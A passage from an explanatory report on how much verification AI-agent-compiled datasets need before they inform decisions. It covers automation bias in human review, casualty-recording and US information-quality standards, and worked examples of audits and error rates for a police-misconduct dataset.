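People are not independent checkers if they see the model's answer first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main test, five workers labelled each of 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when workers had not seen the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when other workers had seen them.

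A model can look much better than it is when it is scored against labels from people who saw its suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The number of quotes labeled with one reason for deciding about vaccination, "basing decisions on data", also rose from 4 to 19. The task was subjective, so some suggestions may have been reasonable improvements, but the labels made with them were not an independent test of the model.

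In the state violence example, the correction would be weaker if the experts deferred to the model's labels in the same way. If they saw the labels and found state violence in 29% of the sample instead of 25%, the corrected estimate would be 28% instead of 24%.

Reviewers also miss errors when the right answer is clear. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures from company reports. The researchers planted the errors but presented the figures as an AI's work. Reviewers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the written rules. A reviewer of conflict data may likewise notice a wrong date but accept a battle labelled as an attack on civilians.

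When reviewers had to supply the correct figure, they rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A project may therefore catch more errors if reviewers can flag a record with one click and someone else corrects it, though they will also flag more correct records. Reviewers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no clear difference.

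Another safeguard is to have people record their own answers before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project in which annotators saw the model's output only after making their initial judgements. The output revealed several examples they had overlooked, and the project still had a record of their unaided judgements.

### Comparing the checks

In blind double coding, two people code each record without seeing the model's answer or each other's. The table compares this method with reviewing the model's suggestions and with spot-checking 456 random records. The figures are for 10,000 records, assuming an error rate of 5% and 3 minutes to code a record from its source.

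| Check | Working time | Errors it catches well | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind double coding of every record | 1,000 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | Slips, invented values and rules that one coder misread | Rules that both coders misread |
| One person reviews every suggestion | 375 to 500 hours | Typing errors and values from the wrong place | Plausible labels that break the codebook |
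| Blind double coding of 456 random records | 46 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | Common types of error, and their overall rate | About 477 of the 500 wrong records |

The lower figure for reviewing suggestions assumes that reviewers save 25% of their time, as experts did with terrorism records. The online workers in the study by Schroeder and colleagues took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per quote) than without them (54 seconds), although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference.

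Evidence from medical reviews gives some support for having two people extract data independently. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found one study, using 30 trials, that compared this method with having one person extract the data and another verify it. Independent extraction produced fewer errors but took 49 minutes longer on average. The review reports a 21.7% difference in error rates, but describes it as both a relative difference and a difference in risk. The choice of method hardly changed the pooled medical results. The review therefore suggests independent extraction by two people for data that determine the conclusions, and a less intensive check for the rest.

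## What should be verified before such data inform a decision?

How much checking a dataset needs depends on what people will do with it. A duplicate entry hardly matters to a reporter looking for a story, but it matters a great deal to a deputy who is accused twice of the same act. Several standards tie the amount of checking to the use, although most cover AI briefly or not at all.

### What existing standards require

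The Standards for Casualty Recording come from organisations that document deaths in armed conflict. Every Casualty Counts' *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording* describes the four years of consultation and drafting that produced the 58 standards in 2016. NATO and UN handbooks refer to them, but they are voluntary. *Practitioner Conformance with the Standards for Casualty Recording* (Brealey, 2020) reprints the main text of each one. Under the standards, recorders must publish their method, set clear rules for which deaths to include, plan for sources that disagree and have a way to avoid duplicates. They should also store every relevant document and keep every entry open to new information. None of the 58 main texts mentions AI.

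The UN human rights office (OHCHR), in its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), tells recorders to aim for two additional independent and reliable sources for any piece of information. One may be enough if the first source has direct knowledge of the event. Recorders also have to establish how each source learned what it reports, so three websites that copied one article don't count as three sources. The UN's preferred standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe" that a certain number of people died in a certain place on a certain date. The guidance describes good practice for UN staff and other recorders, and independent groups can choose whether to adopt it.

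OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written with the University of California, Berkeley, guides online investigations of human rights violations and international crimes. It recommends that investigators record the search terms and search engines that led to relevant material, and the name and version of any automated monitoring tool. For evidence in court, they should save at least the web page's address, its source code and an image of the full page. The protocol also recommends a hash value, a code calculated from a file that shows whether anyone has altered the file.

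An agent can save all of this automatically. The protocol also requires that users or developers be able to explain any automated process in court, which is harder. They can describe the prompt and the steps, but they usually can't explain why a language model chose one label over another. The protocol warns that natural language processing and deep learning, the techniques behind language models, can introduce bias. The protocol is guidance too, but investigators who ignore it may find their evidence harder to defend.

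US information-quality rules bind only federal agencies. The main text, the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002), requires agencies to review information before they release it and to let affected people seek corrections. "Influential" information must meet a higher standard. According to the law firm Sidley's *New US OMB Memo Changes Processes for Data in Agency Rulemakings* (2019), this means information that could strongly affect major government policies or the decisions of private companies. A campaign group can publish a dataset without following these rules, but an agency must follow them if it distributes the dataset in a way that suggests it agrees with the contents.

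The rules cover only what agencies distribute to the public. They would have applied to the Education Department's count of school shootings, but probably not to the Department of Veterans Affairs' list of "munchable" contracts, which was an internal working document. An agency can therefore base a decision on a faulty internal table that the rules don't cover.

US Congress' *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (2025), which the House of Representatives passed on 24 February 2026, would close part of this gap. It would make agencies publish the "critical factual material" behind their rules and guidance, and people could comment on that material where an agency already invites public comment on a proposal. The bill doesn't cover decisions about individual contracts, and it doesn't mention AI. As of May 2026, congress.wiki's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* listed no progress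 after 25 February.

Newer rules do address language models. Government Executive (2025) reports that an OMB memo from December 2025 requires models bought by US agencies to prioritise accuracy and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The memo governs which models agencies buy, and a model that meets its requirements could still produce a table full of duplicates. The European Commission updated its recommendations on generative AI for researchers in May 2026, according to civil.today's *Updated guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026).

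### Six requirements and the errors they guard against

These texts serve different purposes, but they share most of the following requirements.

| Requirement | Closest existing rule | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Published codebook | Casualty recorders set clear rules for inclusion, and explain and date any change | Inconsistent labels, and trends caused by a new definition |
| Stored provenance | Investigators save the page and its address | Fabricated entries, and records that nobody can check once a page has gone |
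| Named responsibility | US agencies tell users which agency is responsible for the data's quality | Errors that everyone assumes someone else has checked |
| Stated error rates | UN recorders explain the data's strengths and weaknesses as far as possible | Lists of candidate records that readers take for confirmed events |
| Corrections route | US agencies let affected people seek corrections | False records that match a false source |
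| Versioned releases | US agencies keep users informed of corrections and revisions | Old copies that keep errors the compiler has already fixed |

The rule on named responsibility comes from a 2019 OMB memo quoted in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The West Midlands case shows why the rule matters, because the chief constable gave MPs two wrong explanations before he learned that Copilot had supplied the invented match.

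A corrections process also needs someone to run it properly. According to Sidley, the same memo aims to have agencies answer correction requests within 120 days and generally bars staff from answering requests about their own work. Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *OMB Improves Implementation of the Data Quality Act* quotes a further instruction to reply point by point. These are good rules for a campaign group too, but a group with three employees may have nobody who didn't work on the dataset.

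The existing rules only partly support stated error rates and versioned releases. OHCHR asks for an explanation of weaknesses, which need not include numbers, and OMB's guidelines call for notice of revisions rather than numbered releases. Going further is useful in practice because the warning "some records may contain errors" is true of a dataset with 1% wrong records and of one with 30%, and because a user can't reproduce last year's total without last year's file.

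Meeting all six requirements wouldn't show how many events a dataset is missing, because a codebook, a saved page and an error rate all concern events that someone has already found. If a use depends on completeness, the dataset also needs to be checked against another list of events.

### How much checking each use needs

The four levels below are based on these standards and the measured errors of agent-compiled datasets. No standards body has issued or tested them. Grading has good precedents. OMB's guidelines require higher quality for more important information, and the Berkeley Protocol recommends more thorough capture when a page may become evidence.

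| Use of the data | What should be in place first |
|---|---|
| Raise a question | A saved source for every record, and a quick look at a few dozen random records |
| Support a public claim or a trend | A published codebook, an audit with a stated error rate for each period compared, and a check of every record behind the headline |
| Allocate money or write a rule | Two people's independent coding of every record that affects the result, an estimate of missing events for each area, and time for those affected to object |
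| Act against a named person or group | A check of every relevant record against original documents, and a chance for the accused to reply |

Suppose an agent has compiled 800 incidents of police misconduct in one state, 300 from 2025 and 500 from 2026. Sixteen records mention a death, and six name the same deputy.

A reporter who wants to know whether there is a story could open 30 random records, which takes about an hour and a half at 3 minutes each. If a fifth of all the records are wrong, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 0.1% (0.8³⁰). If 5% are wrong, that chance is about 21% (0.95³⁰). The check can therefore expose a very bad dataset but can't show that a dataset is good. The reporter could also sort each column, which would reveal a repeated value like the $34 million in the Veterans Affairs table. After these checks, the reporter has a question to put to the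 police, but shouldn't publish the figure of 800.

Before publishing a total, a campaign group would need to audit about 291 records to estimate an error rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points. To claim a trend, it would need a separate error rate for each year. Suppose two people spend about 30 hours independently checking 100 records from 2025 and 200 from 2026. They find that 10% of the 2025 records and 28% of the 2026 records are wrong or repeat another record.

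| | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 300 | 500 | 67% |
| Share wrong or repeated | 10% | 28% | |
| Estimated correct, separate incidents | 270 | 360 | 33% |

The corrected rise is about a third, half the original, with a 95% range of about 22% to 45%. The group also has to confirm that it ran the same searches for both years, and it should check all 16 deaths. It could then report finding about a third more incidents in 2026. It couldn't yet say that misconduct rose by that much, because press coverage and reporting delays may also have differed between the two years.

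Dividing money in proportion to incident counts requires evidence of how many incidents the dataset missed in each place, which checking the existing records cannot provide. Suppose two counties are to share $1 million, and the dataset has 120 correct records for one and 40 for the other. The second county would get $250,000. But if the agent found 80% of incidents in the first county and only 40% in the second, the true numbers are 150 and 100, and the second county should get $400,000.

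The group would have to compare the dataset with an independent second list, county by county. With only 40 records in a county, the estimate may be too uncertain to use, and legislators would then do better to divide the money by population or some other measure. At this level, two people should also code all 800 records independently. That takes about 80 hours, plus time to settle disagreements, which isn't much for a decision about $1 million.

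An overall error rate is of little help in deciding whether to discipline the deputy. If each of the deputy's six records has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. Someone has to find the court filing or disciplinary ruling behind each record and confirm that it concerns this deputy, not someone with the same name. They also need to check whether the records describe six separate incidents and whether any charges were later dropped. The deputy should see the evidence and have time to answer it. Even then, the dataset is only a starting point for an investigation, and a disciplinary body still has to apply its own standard of proof.

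Naming a police department as the worst in the state requires checking the other departments too. A department that publishes its disciplinary rulings will probably have more records in the dataset than one that keeps them secret, so a ranking would make the more open department look worse.

People will also reuse data for purposes the compiler never planned. The 2019 memo tells agencies to consider such "downstream" uses before they release data, according to FEDweek. A compiler can't anticipate them all, so anyone who uses the data for a more serious purpose should do the extra checks or commission them.

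### Would strict rules do more harm than good?

Strict rules could exclude data from small organisations. Brealey assessed four casualty recorders that already knew the Standards for Casualty Recording and had agreed to take part. Only 15 of the 58 standards (26%) were fully met by every organisation to which they applied. All four organisations had something to improve, so a rule that required meeting every standard would have excluded them all. Smaller teams had trouble dividing the work between people. Only two of the four organisations published their full method, and some doubted that readers would use the extra detail enough to justify the staff time.

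Shared audits could lower the cost, because one trained team could check datasets from several groups. OHCHR already assesses whether civil society organisations apply its verification standard when it selects data providers for a UN indicator, and Brealey suggests that the method used to assess the four recorders could lead to accreditation. But someone still has to pay the auditors, and witnesses may not have agreed to let them see confidential files. Accreditation also covers an organisation's methods, so problems with a model it has only just started using might go undetected. Audits will probably be hardest to arrange where violence is worst, since security concerns kept Brealey from studying recorders in places with active conflict.

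Powerful opponents can also use quality rules to obstruct evidence. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *New Guidelines on the Use of Scientific Information Issued by OMB* explains that the 2019 OMB memo requires agencies to describe influential analyses well enough for "qualified third parties" to reproduce them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Four New (Old) Ways the White House is Trying to Restrict Science* objects that outsiders can't reproduce a health study without raw data, which researchers may have to keep private. It also warns that correction requests could be used to cause delay. E&E News quotes Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, who defends the memo, as saying that it doesn't make reproducibility "a litmus test".

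Both problems could affect the misconduct dataset. Victims' statements may have to stay private, although an auditor could read them in confidence. A police union could also ask for corrections to all 800 records. At 30 minutes per reply, answering would take 400 hours, five times as long as having two people code the whole dataset. The group could require evidence with each request and answer requests about records that name people first, but a well-funded union could still keep it busy for months.

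Checks can also delay warnings in an emergency. OHCHR accepts that recorders may release some information almost immediately, for example to reduce civilian casualties. It quotes the UN mission in Libya, which told readers that its casualty figures were probably incomplete and might change. Three of the four groups that Brealey studied kept uncertain events private until they knew more, while the fourth could publish them with the label "contested".

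Labeling unconfirmed entries as provisional allows a warning to go out before the checks are finished. The labels work best in a separate column, with a date for the next review, so that users can leave those entries out of a total. People will still copy the total without the label, and a later correction may come too late, so officials also have to consider whether they can reverse the action. Sending observers to a town because of one unconfirmed report does little harm if the report is false, but dismissing an officer on the same evidence could do lasting damage.

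A third objection is that these rules hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. ACLED's three rounds of review are unusual, and the false reports of school shootings came from forms people had filled in. A rule that required audits only for agent-compiled data would not have applied to those reports. The same rules should therefore apply to both kinds of data, and auditors should not know whether a person or a model made each record. If the model's records contain fewer serious errors, they are the better evidence. The Berkeley Protocol similarly accepts manual or automatic documentation as long as it is consistent and thorough.

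Some differences remain even under equal rules. A model can repeat one misreading across all 800 records, and an update can suddenly change its labels, so a project needs to store the model's version and prompts and repeat the audit after each change. Agents also produce records much faster than people can check them. If an agent compiled 100,000 records, having two people code each one would take about 10,000 hours. An audit of about 450 would give a good estimate of the overall error rate but leave nearly all the accusations against individual officers unchecked.
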